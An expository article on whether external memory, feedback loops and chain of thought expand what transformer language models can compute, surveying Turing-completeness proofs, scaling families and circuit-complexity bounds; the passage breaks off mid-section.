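# Language models with external memory and feedback loops: whether they compute more or only work better

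## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model is a trained network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. Every such model reads only a limited amount of text at a time. Developers work around this limit with software that saves what the model has written and feeds parts of it back later. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (January 2023), Dale Schuurmans asked whether such an external feedback loop is "merely useful" or expands the range of computations that the whole system can perform.

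Schuurmans, a computer scientist at Google Brain and the University of Alberta, answered that external memory widens the range of computations a language model can perform. He proved that one existing model, without changes to its weights, can simulate a universal computer if it has unlimited memory to read from and write to. How much this matters to people who use language models depends on what "range of computations" means. The phrase has an exact sense, which dates from the 1930s, and several looser ones that people easily confuse with it.

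### How a model writes, and where the loop comes in

A language model given the text "The capital of France is" returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary, with "Paris" presumably near the top. A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. The program may pick at random, in proportion to the probabilities, or it may always take the most probable token. Schuurmans used the second method so that the same text would always lead to the same continuation.

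Ordinary text generation therefore already contains a loop, since each token the model produces becomes part of its input. In a chain of thought, the model uses this loop to write intermediate text and read it back before answering. The context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read in one pass, limits how much of this text it can use at once. Schuurmans gave 4,096 tokens as an example in early 2023. Later models have much larger windows, but these are still finite.

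An agent is a language model that software runs repeatedly, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. Suppose an agent has to repair an accounting program of several hundred files, too many to fit in the window together. The model reads one failing test and two files and proposes a change, and the software applies the change and runs the tests. The model then adds a line to a notes file, "rounding fixed in the invoices, refunds still wrong, check the currency table next." Thirty steps later, the first two files are no longer in the window, but the software can put the line from the notes file back into it.

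The notes file is an external memory, which is storage outside the context window that the system can write to and read from. The whole arrangement is a feedback loop because outputs, or the results of acting on them, become later inputs. Some of these inputs are the model's own text. The test results are external feedback, which is information that enters the loop from outside the model. The context manager is the program that decides which stored text enters the context window at each step. It is part of the harness, which is all the software around the model, including the tools and the loop.

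A system can have memory or feedback without the other. An agent that sees only the latest test result has feedback but no lasting memory, while a log that no later step reads provides storage but no feedback loop. Schuurmans considered methods that return earlier results to the model, such as least-to-most prompting, in which the model breaks a hard question into simpler ones and then receives each of these again with the answers found so far. He added a memory that could grow without limit and asked what the combination could compute.

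### Finite automata, Turing machines and the universal machine

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and a table gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The machine starts in "even", switches state on every 1, and stays in the same state on every 0. This works for a string of any length, but a finite automaton's only record of what it has read is its current state.

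Schuurmans points out that a language model with a bounded window falls into this class as long as it chooses tokens deterministically. Because the vocabulary and the window are both finite, the window can hold only a finite number of texts, and each text determines the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, for example, the number of possible texts has more than 19,000 digits, but it is still fixed.

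The other machine comes from Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). At the time, "computer" meant a person who calculates, and Turing described the essentials of what such a person does. The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, and Turing also supposed that only a finite number of "states of mind" matter to the work. He argued that neither restriction limits the calculation much, because someone who needs to keep track of more can write more down.

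A Turing machine is a finite controller attached to an unlimited tape. The tape is divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol from a finite alphabet, and the machine scans one square at a time. A finite table determines what it does at each step. In Schuurmans's notation, an entry has the form f(q, σ) = (σ′, m, q′), which means that in state q, with symbol σ under the head, the machine writes σ′, moves one square left or right according to m, and enters state q′. Some of what the machine writes is the result, and the rest is what Turing called "rough notes", which it may later erase.

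One passage in Turing's paper describes a situation close to the repair agent's. A person doing a calculation keeps breaking off, going away and forgetting all about it, but can still continue the work if each sitting ends with a note of instructions for the next. Turing took this to the extreme of one step per sitting, where each note must enable the worker to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape then completely determine the state of the calculation, so the worker doesn't have to remember anything.

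Each Turing machine described so far does one job, but Turing also showed how to build a single machine that can do all of them. A machine's table is finite, so it can be written on a tape as a string of symbols. The universal Turing machine reads another machine's description from its tape, looks up the rule for that machine's present state and symbol, carries out the rule, and repeats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), it consists of a memory that holds both instructions and data and a control mechanism that reads and obeys the instructions, which is the basic logical plan of nearly every modern digital computer. A system is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can. To prove that a new system is Turing-complete, it is enough to show that it can simulate one universal machine, as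 Schuurmans's proof does.

Turing machines are the measure of what can be computed because of the Church-Turing thesis, named for Turing and the logician Alonzo Church. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Logicians call a finite list of exact instructions an effective method if a person could follow it with pencil and paper, without any insight or ingenuity, and if following it without error yields the result in a finite number of steps. Nobody can prove the thesis as one proves a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal notion, and Turing conceded that all arguments for it are bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The evidence for it is still good, because Church started from a quite different definition of computability that didn't involve machines, and the two definitions pick out exactly the same functions.

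The thesis implies a limit on what language models can compute. If it is right, a system that is already Turing-complete can compute every effectively calculable function, so adding memory or a loop cannot give it any more of them. Some well-defined problems are beyond this limit. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, from the description of an arbitrary Turing machine, whether it stops or runs forever. No Turing machine solves it for all cases, and neither will a language model that only computes, with or without a notes file.

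### A string and its copy

A simple task shows the difference between a machine with a fixed number of states and a machine with a tape. The task is to decide whether a text of any length belongs to the language x#x, which consists of every text made of a string x of 0s and 1s, then the separator #, then the same x again. For example, 01#01 belongs to the language and 01#10 does not.

Suppose a finite automaton with k states could do this. There are 2ⁿ different strings of length n, which is more than k when n is large enough. Two different strings of that length, u and v, must then leave the automaton in the same state just before the separator. If #u comes next, the automaton must either accept both u#u and v#u or reject both. But u#u belongs and v#u does not, so it gets one of them wrong. This argument is an instance of a theorem in lecture notes from Boston University that if every pair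 of strings in a set has some continuation that separates them, an automaton needs at least as many states as the set has members. Strings of 20 symbols already require over a million states, and each further symbol doubles the number.

Automata fail at this task only when the length of x is unlimited. If x has a maximum length, some automaton with enough states can perform the task, but raising the maximum requires a bigger automaton.

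A Turing machine does not have to be rebuilt to compare longer strings. *Turing Machines*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, describes the procedure. The machine reads the first symbol, crosses it out, and stores it by entering one of two states. It then moves right past the # to the first symbol not yet crossed out and compares the two. If they match, it crosses out the second symbol too, then goes back and repeats the process with the next one. On 01#01, the tape changes to X1#01, X1#X1, XX#X1 and finally XX#XX, and the machine then checks that nothing is left over. The controller never holds more than one symbol of x, and the crosses on the tape record its progress, so the same few states work for strings of any length.

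Turing used nearly the same example to explain why his machine may look at only a few squares at once. A reader who finds "Theorem 157767733443477" cited in a very long paper cannot recognise the number at a glance and has to compare it with the earlier theorem's number figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

How a system can access its memory also matters. A stack, for example, is a store that allows symbols to be added or removed only at the top. Ursinus College's *Turing Machine Examples* (2023) explains that an automaton with one stack cannot recognize strings of the form x#x, even if the stack can grow without limit. The symbols of the first copy come off the stack in reverse order, while the second copy presents them in their original order. An agent that can consult an enormous archive only in a similarly restricted way may be similarly limited, so a claim of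 universality has to specify the read and write operations as well as the size of the store.

### Four senses of "more powerful"

Adding an unlimited tape to a finite automaton makes it more powerful in the sense that theorists of computation usually intend, because the new machine can compute functions that the old one could not. One example is the function that returns "yes" for members of x#x and "no" for everything else. The unlimited tape is an idealisation. Every real memory is finite, so a laptop is strictly speaking a finite automaton too, and Schuurmans states his conclusion on the condition that the model has "access to an unbounded external memory". The idealisation is harmless for many purposes, because one can add storage to a laptop without changing its processor. But it would be misleading to apply the theorem to a notes file of a particular size.

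In another sense, a system is more powerful if it computes the same functions using less time or space. The University of Illinois lecture notes *Turing Machines* (2016) give an example. A Turing machine with two tapes can reverse a string of n bits in a number of steps proportional to n, while a machine with one tape needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n². Both machines can reverse every string, so neither is more powerful in the first sense. The crossing-out procedure for x#x is slow in the same way, because it makes a round trip for every symbol, or about two million moves when x has 1,000 symbols. The Church-Turing thesis does not address how much time or space a computation takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the truth-table test, which mechanically determines whether a formula of propositional logic is true under all circumstances. The test is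 an effective method, but it is unworkable in practice for formulas with more than a few variables because each added variable doubles the size of the table.

People who train models will care more about what a system can learn to compute. Training may not find a procedure even if some setting of the network's weights would carry it out. Schuurmans contrasts his result with earlier proofs that certain neural networks are universal. In those proofs, researchers manipulated the weights, typically using numbers of unlimited or very high precision, and as far as he knew, the proofs do not carry over to existing language models with their weights unchanged. His own proof involves no training either. He wrote the prompts by hand and showed that a suitable set exists for one model, but he did not show whether any model would find such a procedure by itself.

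Reliability is the sense closest to what users notice. A proof that a loop simulates a universal machine requires every step to be correct. Schuurmans reports that the behaviour he relied on was "brittle". Not every large model he considered succeeded, and he could not get reliable results for "if, then, else" instructions, so he rewrote them all as plain "if, then". A loop can make a system less reliable, because a wrong mark on the tape becomes input to everything after it. But it can also help correct errors. The repair agent's test run may expose a mistake that the model would otherwise have left in place, though this does not add to the functions the agent could compute in principle.

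The answer to Schuurmans's question can depend on which sense is meant, even for the same system. If the whole accounting program fits comfortably into the window, this repair needs no computation that only the notes file makes possible, though the file may well save rereading or keep a half-finished plan from getting lost. By contrast, a language model that simulates a universal Turing machine one tape square at a time has gained as much as possible in the first sense, but it would be extremely impractical for adding up a column of invoices.

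Even in the first sense, a yes or no means little until we specify what may grow with the input. The argument about x#x works against a single model whose window stays the same size, but not against a series of ever larger models, each with a window long enough for its inputs.

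## Stating what is fixed and what may grow

Since 2019, computer scientists have published more than a dozen papers arguing that transformers are Turing-complete or can simulate Turing machines. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its central operation is attention, which scores the tokens in the network's window for relevance to one another and blends information from them according to the scores. The papers disagree about what counts as a transformer. *Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), labels the claim that transformers are Turing-complete "too informal" and replaces it with a claim about a transformer that uses one special kind of attention, has numbers marking each token's position, and may write intermediate steps. This version still doesn't specify what has to grow as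 the input grows.

### One step of a fixed system

In *Position: The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) describe a deployed language model as a triple (T, D, C), which they call a fixed Transformer system. T is a trained transformer with constant weights, window length and numerical precision (the number of bits used for each number inside the network). It is a function from Σᴺ to Δ(Σ), where Σ is the vocabulary, Σᴺ is the set of texts of N tokens, and Δ(Σ) is the set of probability distributions over the next token.

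D is the decoding rule, which turns the probabilities into one token, for instance by taking the most probable. C is the context manager. It keeps a string r, which starts as the user's input and can be much longer than the window. C has two parts, C_w and C_r. At each step, C_w selects a text w = C_w(r) from r for the model to read, the model produces a token y = D(T(w)), and C_r updates the string to r′ = C_r(y, r).

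Suppose the window holds six tokens and the input is 111+111=, the sum 3 + 3 in tally marks, which takes eight tokens. A very simple system can solve this sum, which Cui and colleagues use on their conference poster. At each step, C gives the model the first six tokens of r, then deletes the first token of r and adds the model's new token at the end. In the first step, w is 111+11. If T is a network that repeats a leading 1, D picks 1, and r becomes 11+111=1. Two more steps turn r into +111=111. For a leading +, the model writes an empty symbol, which C ignores, leaving r as 111=111. After three more steps, r is =111111. For a leading =, the model writes a token that halts the system, and the answer is the string after the equals sign. The same system can add 300 and 300 in about 600 steps, although its model never reads more than six tokens at once.

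Real agents fit this scheme with a more complicated C. For the agent that repairs the accounting program, r would include the code, the notes file and the test results. Software with no memory feature still has a context manager of a kind. *Transformers as Markov processes* points to a line of code in one GPT implementation that crops any text longer than the window.

The poster also shows another way to handle longer sums, which is to use a bigger model for each one. A model with a window of 4 tokens handles 1+1=, a model with a window of 6 handles 11+11=, and so on. Cui and colleagues call such a series a scaling family. The models' window, precision, width or depth may grow with the input.

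A fixed system has to work for every input length, whereas a scaling family may use a different model for each length. The existence of such a family is a weak condition on its own, since even finite automata can recognise strings of the form x#x if each length may have its own automaton. Proofs about scaling families are informative because they show how fast the models have to grow with input length.

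### Where the proofs put the tape

A network with a fixed number of weights has no tape, so a proof that it can simulate a Turing machine needs another place to store the tape's contents. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) stored them in the digits of the numbers that the network computes. They studied recurrent networks, in which each unit repeatedly computes a weighted sum of the units' previous values and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. They proved that such networks can simulate every Turing machine if the values are exact fractions, and that about 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

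Their method stores a stack of bits in one number. A stack s₁, s₂, s₃, …, with s₁ on top, becomes z = (2s₁ + 1)/4 + (2s₂ + 1)/4² + (2s₃ + 1)/4³ + …, so the stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read the top bit, the network computes 4z − 2 and clips it to between 0 and 1. The result is 1 if the top bit is 1, because z is then at least 3/4, and 0 if the top bit is 0, because z is then below 1/2. To remove a 1 from the top, the network computes 4z − 3, which turns 55/64 into 7/16, the code for the stack 0, 1. To put a bit b on top, it computes z/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Two such stacks make a tape, with one holding the symbols to the left of the head and the other holding the rest. To move the head, the network takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.

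Each stored bit uses two binary digits of z, so a stack of a million bits needs a number with two million binary digits. A 64-bit number can hold a stack of at most 32 bits.

*Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) sets out to prove a result of the same kind for transformers, but most of the tape is implicit in the history of the transformer's outputs. At every step the transformer adds an entry to its output that records the simulated machine's state, the symbol under the head and the last move. It never overwrites anything, and all later steps can attend to all earlier entries.

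To simulate one step of the machine, the network of Pérez and colleagues first applies the machine's table to the latest entry, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction of the move. It then works out the head's position by averaging all the moves so far, counting a move right as 1 and a move left as −1. After right, right and left, the average is 1/3, which is the head's position divided by the number of moves. The network then finds the most recent step at which the head was on that square and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there. If the head has never been on the square, the symbol is blank, except while the machine is still reading its input. The lookup requires hard attention, which picks the entry with the best score and ignores the others, whereas models in practice blend them.

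The network also has to distinguish step 1,000,000 from step 1,000,001, so each entry carries the exact values of n, 1/n and 1/n² for its position n. These values need more bits as n grows, but Pérez and colleagues find that about log T bits are enough for a computation of T steps. A million steps therefore takes only roughly 20 bits of precision, while the network has to attend to a million entries. Their transformer stores its data in the growing window and needs the growing precision only to distinguish positions.

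Their construction needs even this modest growth in precision. With fixed precision there are only finitely many position labels, so the labels only enlarge the alphabet. Pérez and colleagues prove that, without position labels, their network's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in its input. It must give the same answer for aabb and aaabbb, so it can't tell whether the number of a's is even, which a finite automaton can do with two states. They conclude that their transformers are not Turing-complete at fixed precision.

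Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, reach the opposite conclusion. Both theorems can be correct because the two papers define a transformer differently. Li and Wang keep the number of bits in the whole model constant and let only the window grow. They prove that a transformer with a window of length s(n), where n is the length of the input, can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in s(n) squares of tape. The window serves as the tape in their construction. Their later paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduces the number of steps the simulation takes, but the window still has to grow in proportion to s(n).

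Cui and colleagues sorted 14 such papers by what their proofs allow to grow. In the table below, n is the input length, t is the number of tokens generated so far, and s(n) is the memory the computation needs. Precision is the number of bits that represent one token inside the model.

| Window length | Precision | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| n + t | unbounded | 6 |
| n + t | polynomial in n | 1 |
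| n + t | proportional to log(n + t) | 4 |
| n + t | constant | 1 |
| n | unbounded | 1 |
| n | proportional to log n | 1 |
| s(n) | constant | 1 |

The numbers add up to 15 because one paper contains two constructions. Cui and colleagues found no explicit limit on precision in three of the papers, so the precision listed for those is their own reading. Some of the papers claim only to simulate a Turing machine on a given input, rather than claiming Turing-completeness. None of the 14 keeps the window constant, and only two keep the precision constant. Cui and colleagues found only two papers that keep both constant, Schuurmans's 2023 proof and a 2024 paper he wrote with two colleagues. In both, the unlimited storage is outside the window.

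### Circuit families, and whether the window belongs to the model

Cui and colleagues compare scaling families to families of Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input wires, so a circuit for 8 bits cannot take a ninth. In 1972, Savage proved that if a Turing machine solves a problem in T(n) steps, then for each n a circuit with on the order of T(n)² gates solves it for inputs of length n. Every ordinary program therefore has a matching family of circuits, but nobody concludes that a circuit is a universal computer. Cui and colleagues think people should be just as reluctant to call a transformer a universal computer if its window has to grow.

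The comparison is fair for deployed models but somewhat unfair to Pérez and colleagues. The circuits in a family need not have anything in common. For example, we could number all Turing machines and, for inputs of length n, choose a circuit that always answers "yes" if machine n halts on a blank tape, and one that always answers "no" if it doesn't. This family solves a version of the halting problem, although no algorithm could tell us which circuit to use for each n. By contrast, once Pérez and colleagues have chosen a machine to simulate, their transformer uses the same weights and the same formula for the positions on inputs of every length. If we count the window as part of the model, this is a family of models; otherwise, it is one model with a growing window.

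In the first version of his blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete? A Good Disguise Is All You Need* (2023), Hessameddin Akhlaghpour wrote that it is easy to prove that transformers are not Turing-complete, because a finite-state machine can simulate any of them. He had assumed that each transformer has a maximum context window. He withdrew the argument after readers convinced him that the architecture itself imposes no maximum, since attention can in principle process a sequence of any length.

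Akhlaghpour was still sceptical in his revised post of October 2024. Of the sixteen papers he examined, he found that five wrongly claim Turing-completeness for their models, eight present Turing-complete models that differ from transformers in critical ways, and three make no such claim but are easy to misread, with some overlap between the groups. He concluded that nobody had yet shown the standard transformer to be Turing-complete without add-ons or changes to its essential properties. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, have since proved the result for softmax attention, which blends entries as practical models do. For arbitrary languages, the proof requires an encoding of the tokens' relative positions. It weakens Akhlaghpour's conclusion but doesn't meet Cui and colleagues' standard, because both the window and the precision grow.

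Cui and colleagues credit Akhlaghpour's post as their inspiration, but they are stricter about what may grow. Akhlaghpour accepts any finite precision as an implementation choice, much like moving to a computer with more memory, and rejects only infinite precision. Cui and colleagues count a model with a longer window or higher precision as a different model. On their poster they concede that a longer window usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, but they still treat window length as a property of the model because nobody can rely on the same weights to work well at the new length.

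For trained models, this seems the better rule. Pérez and colleagues mention that the original transformer struggles with inputs longer than those it saw in training. But they designed their own network by hand and proved that it works at every length, so Akhlaghpour's view is reasonable for that network. The problem arises when someone applies a theorem about the hand-designed network to a product with a fixed window.

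### Every real computer is finite too

An obvious objection to this strictness is that it would also disqualify ordinary computers. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000,000 tokens has 100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000 possible full windows. A laptop with 16 GB of memory has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, and so about 10^(3.9 × 10¹⁰) possible memory states, which is far more but still finite. The window holds about 2 megabytes, and the laptop's memory holds nearly 8,000 times as much. If everyone calls the laptop a universal computer, it seems arbitrary to refuse the name to the language model because it has finitely many states.

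A laptop's owner can add storage without changing the processor. A program that compares two long strings on a disk carries on when the owner attaches a second disk. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) express the usual understanding in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, where they say that a modern computer can perform arbitrary computable tasks "within its available resources".

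This reply is slightly too strong. Processors find data by numerical address, and addresses have a fixed length. An old 8-bit processor with 16-bit addresses can reach only 65,536 bytes, however much memory is added. A Turing machine avoids this limit because it has no addresses and moves only one square at a time. A processor can do the same if it treats its storage as a row of disks and signals an operator to load the next or previous one. Time, energy and wear would still stop it eventually.

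The objection succeeds against anyone who dismisses language models simply for being finite. But it doesn't make the bare model universal, because a context window isn't much like a disk. When the input outgrows the window, the owner has to get a model with a longer one or stretch the existing window, which may not work. An external memory avoids this problem because the notes file can grow from ten lines to ten million while T, D and C stay the same, provided that C can find the right lines.

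People still make universality claims without mentioning any of this. In February 2026, MIT's Poggio Lab described the transformer as "a fully capable, programmable computer" and compared its components to the logic gates and RAM of a classical machine. The comparison may well be accurate, but a fixed number of gates and a fixed amount of RAM make a finite automaton. Someone who meets such a claim could ask:

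- What may grow with the input: the window, the precision, the number of layers, a store outside the model, or nothing at all?
- Does one set of weights serve inputs of every length? If so, did somebody prove this for weights chosen by hand, or test it on a trained model?
- Does the proof give one system that can run any program, or a new system for each Turing machine?
- How does the system read and write its storage, and how many bits does it need to find its place there?
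- What can the context manager do by itself? If it can run arbitrary Python code, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the model does.

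## Finding the limits of one pass and of chain of thought

A transformer uses the same number of processing rounds for every token it produces. A model with 60 layers processes the text in 60 rounds, one per layer, and must then output probabilities for the next token. A longer text makes each round bigger, because the network compares more tokens, but it doesn't add rounds. A single pass may therefore be poorly suited to a question that needs 1,000 operations in sequence, however many operations the network performs in parallel.

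### One pass as a shallow circuit

The depth of a Boolean circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If all gates at the same level work at the same time, the depth measures how long the circuit takes. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by families of circuits whose depth is the same for inputs of every length n and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The circuits may use NOT gates, AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

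Majority gates make these circuits good at counting. TC⁰ circuits can add up n numbers, multiply and divide long numbers, and sort a list. They can also decide the language x#x, which no finite automaton can do. The circuit compares each symbol on the left with the one in the same position on the right, all at once, and one large AND gate checks that every pair matched. This takes only a few levels, however long x is.

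William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that one pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰ if its numbers have a precision of about log n bits. To compute attention, the network multiplies short lists of numbers for each pair of tokens, applies the exponential function, adds up at most n terms and divides. Circuits of constant depth can do all of this at that precision. Each layer therefore needs only constant depth, and so does a fixed number of layers. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2025) extends the bound to numbers whose length in bits grows as a power of n, so even this much higher precision does not take one pass beyond TC⁰. The circuits in these results are uniform, meaning that a simple algorithm can produce the circuit for each n. This excludes circuit families such as the one that solves a version of the halting problem.

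Both bounds concern scaling families, in which the context window and numerical precision grow with input length. This makes an upper bound stronger, because if such a family cannot solve problems outside TC⁰, a more restricted model cannot either.

### Five objects and an unproved conjecture

Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE, and the task is to name their order after a list of n swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, and then swapping positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough.

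Five objects have only 120 arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track them through lists of any length. As far as anyone knows, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size cannot, so the task is the opposite of x#x in this respect.

The evidence comes from a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s about NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth is proportional to log n. Barrington showed how to turn any such circuit into a polynomial-length list of rearrangements of five objects, so that the final arrangement gives the circuit's output. Each rearrangement takes only a few swaps. A TC⁰ circuit family that could track the five objects would therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Barrington's translation doesn't work with only four objects, and TC⁰ circuits can track those.

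Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. The upper bound on transformers and Barrington's translation are both theorems, but the conclusion that no transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass depends on this conjecture. Nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

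The conjecture also applies only when n grows without limit and the depth stays fixed. A parallel machine can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 20 rounds for a million swaps. Li and Wang report that Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a 2025 paper that transformers whose depth grows with log n can recognise every regular language (every language that some finite automaton recognises) without chain of thought. This too is a scaling family, because the number of layers grows with n. But log n grows so slowly that a model with several dozen layers might have enough depth for quite long lists, if training led it to the pairing method.

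### How the number of written steps matters

Chain of thought is the simplest feedback loop, because it needs no store outside the context window and no information from outside the model. To track the five objects, the model writes down their arrangement after each swap. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap. Every pass is as shallow as before, but the passes now run in sequence, and a list of n swaps takes at least n passes.

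Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much power a transformer gains from a given number of steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). It gains little if the number of steps is proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. An input of a million tokens would then allow a chain of about 20 tokens, or a small multiple of that. A chain this short takes up only about log n bits, so a machine with about that much working memory can store it and recompute each pass whenever it needs a value. The problems that such a machine can solve form the class L.

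*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), by Qiu and colleagues, concludes from this that if L is smaller than the class NL, a transformer with a logarithmic number of steps cannot solve the hardest problems in NL. NL contains the problems that a machine with the same small memory could solve if it always guessed correctly when it had a choice. One of the hardest is finding whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one given place to another. L is conjectured to be smaller than NL, but this too is unproved.

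A linear number of steps makes a clearer difference. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that it allows a transformer with a slightly generalised form of the usual normalisation of its internal numbers to recognise every regular language, and so to track the five objects. They also showed that linear chains cannot go beyond what a Turing machine can compute on a tape proportional to the length of the input. With a polynomial number of steps and a further generalisation of the normalisation, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, the class known as P.

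These positive results concern a family of models that grows with the input. The window has to hold the input and the whole chain of thought, and the precision grows with the logarithm of their combined length. The results don't imply that a model with a window of 100,000 tokens can solve every problem in P, because the chain may not fit.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, with T steps, transformers of constant depth and constant precision can solve any problem that circuits with T gates can solve. In effect, the model evaluates the circuit one gate at a time, writing down each gate's output and looking up earlier outputs when a later gate needs them. To look them up, it must tell positions apart, so the lists of numbers that represent tokens have to grow with log n. According to Li and Wang, a Turing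 machine that runs for t steps corresponds to a circuit of about t log t gates. A million steps would therefore take about 20 million tokens, ignoring constant factors.

This is a scaling family only in the loosest sense, because the circuits for different input lengths need have nothing in common. Li, Liu and colleagues also showed that, in a single pass, transformers with constant precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s, so this limit on one pass, unlike the one about the five objects, doesn't depend on a conjecture.

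They also trained transformers of various depths on tasks that seem to require many consecutive operations, such as composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number in modular arithmetic, and computing the output of a circuit. The models were much more accurate when they wrote out intermediate steps, especially the models with few layers. This agrees with the theory, since models with few layers can perform the fewest consecutive operations in one pass. However, the models were trained on examples that included the correct intermediate steps, so the experiments do not show whether a model would discover a suitable chain by itself.

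### Trading a longer window against a longer chain

In the results above, the context window must be long enough to hold everything the model has written. This is wasteful for problems that need a lot of time but little memory. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a program can search for a solution while storing only the current position and a little bookkeeping, though the search may take an enormous number of moves.

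Li and Wang proved that a transformer with a window of length s(n) can compute whatever a Turing machine can with s(n) squares of tape. If the window can grow as a power of n, one transformer design can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is probably much larger than P. The window never has to grow as fast as the running time, because Ryan Williams proved in 2025 that a Turing machine can do any computation of t steps in about √(t log t) squares of tape, although it may need far more steps to do so.

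Li and Wang's construction treats the window as a queue. Each token represents one tape symbol and one state of the simulated machine. To choose the next token, the transformer needs the symbol in the window's oldest token and the state in its newest. A single layer with a single attention head can find both and look up the right entry in the machine's table. The new token then enters the window at one end and the oldest drops out at the other, so the tape cycles through the window. Moving the machine's head to the right is easy, but moving it to the left requires cycling the whole tape through once, which takes about s(n) tokens.

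The position encoding marks the oldest token in the window, so it must change when a longer tape puts that token farther away. Li and Wang give an explicit formula for this change and keep the rest of the model fixed. The result still concerns a scaling family, though the scaling is about as mild as it can be.

The construction is also slow. For a computation of a billion steps on a million squares, the chain would have about 10¹⁵ tokens. In their later paper, Li and Wang shorten the chain by using many queues. They split each tape into two stacks at the head, and store each stack in a series of queues of increasing size. The symbols near the head are in the smallest queues, where the machine can reach them quickly. It rarely has to move symbols to or from the large queues, so these moves add little work per step on average.

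The number of tokens for each simulated step is now proportional to s(n)^(6k/K), where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of layers times the number of attention heads per layer. With two tapes and K = 24, the exponent is 1/2, so a tape of a million squares needs about 1,000 tokens per step instead of a million. Li and Wang put K at between 1,000 and 10,000 for modern language models. With two tapes and K = 6,000, the factor s(n)^(6k/K) stays below 2 for any tape that could physically exist, although this leaves out a constant that depends on the construction.

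Each new token also needs to attend to only a few earlier tokens, at fixed distances that can be as simple as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The work per token therefore stays constant, whereas ordinary attention compares each new token with everything in the window. This finding concerns what a transformer can express, and Li and Wang did not train a model to work this way.

Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, let the model erase intermediate steps it no longer needs, so the window can be short without making the chain longer. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Brosamle and Eckstein construct a transformer whose weights and internal values are all −1, 0 or 1. It writes one token for each step of the simulated machine, but the builder has to know the maximum number of steps in advance, because the number of layers and the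 size of the vectors grow with the logarithm of that maximum.

The next table, adapted from a comparison by Li and Wang, gives the resources needed to simulate t steps of a Turing machine that uses s squares of tape on an input of length n. The entries leave out constant factors, and the exponent c can be made as small as one likes by giving the model enough heads and layers.

| Construction | Precision | Vector size | Window | Tokens written |
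|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | log t | constant | n + t | t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024 paper | log t | constant | n + t | t |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | constant | log t | t log t | t log t |
| Yang and colleagues | log t | constant | s | t |
| Li and Wang, first paper | constant | constant | s | t · s |
| Li and Wang, later paper | constant | constant | s | t · sᶜ |

By the standard of Cui and colleagues, every row describes a scaling family, because the window grows in all of them.

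### One set of weights for inputs of every length

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, asked what a transformer can do if its weights and position encoding stay the same for inputs of every length. They let it read the whole input and its whole chain of thought, however long these become. A fixed system would also have a constant window, but an unlimited window can only help the model, so it makes a negative theorem stronger. They required only that the final answer be correct and let the chain take any form.

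The first theorem covers transformers with finite precision, where every number in the network keeps q decimal places and any number above 10^q becomes "infinite". Such a transformer cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. It fails even on long enough sums of the form 1+1+1+…, because it eventually loses count of the "+1"s.

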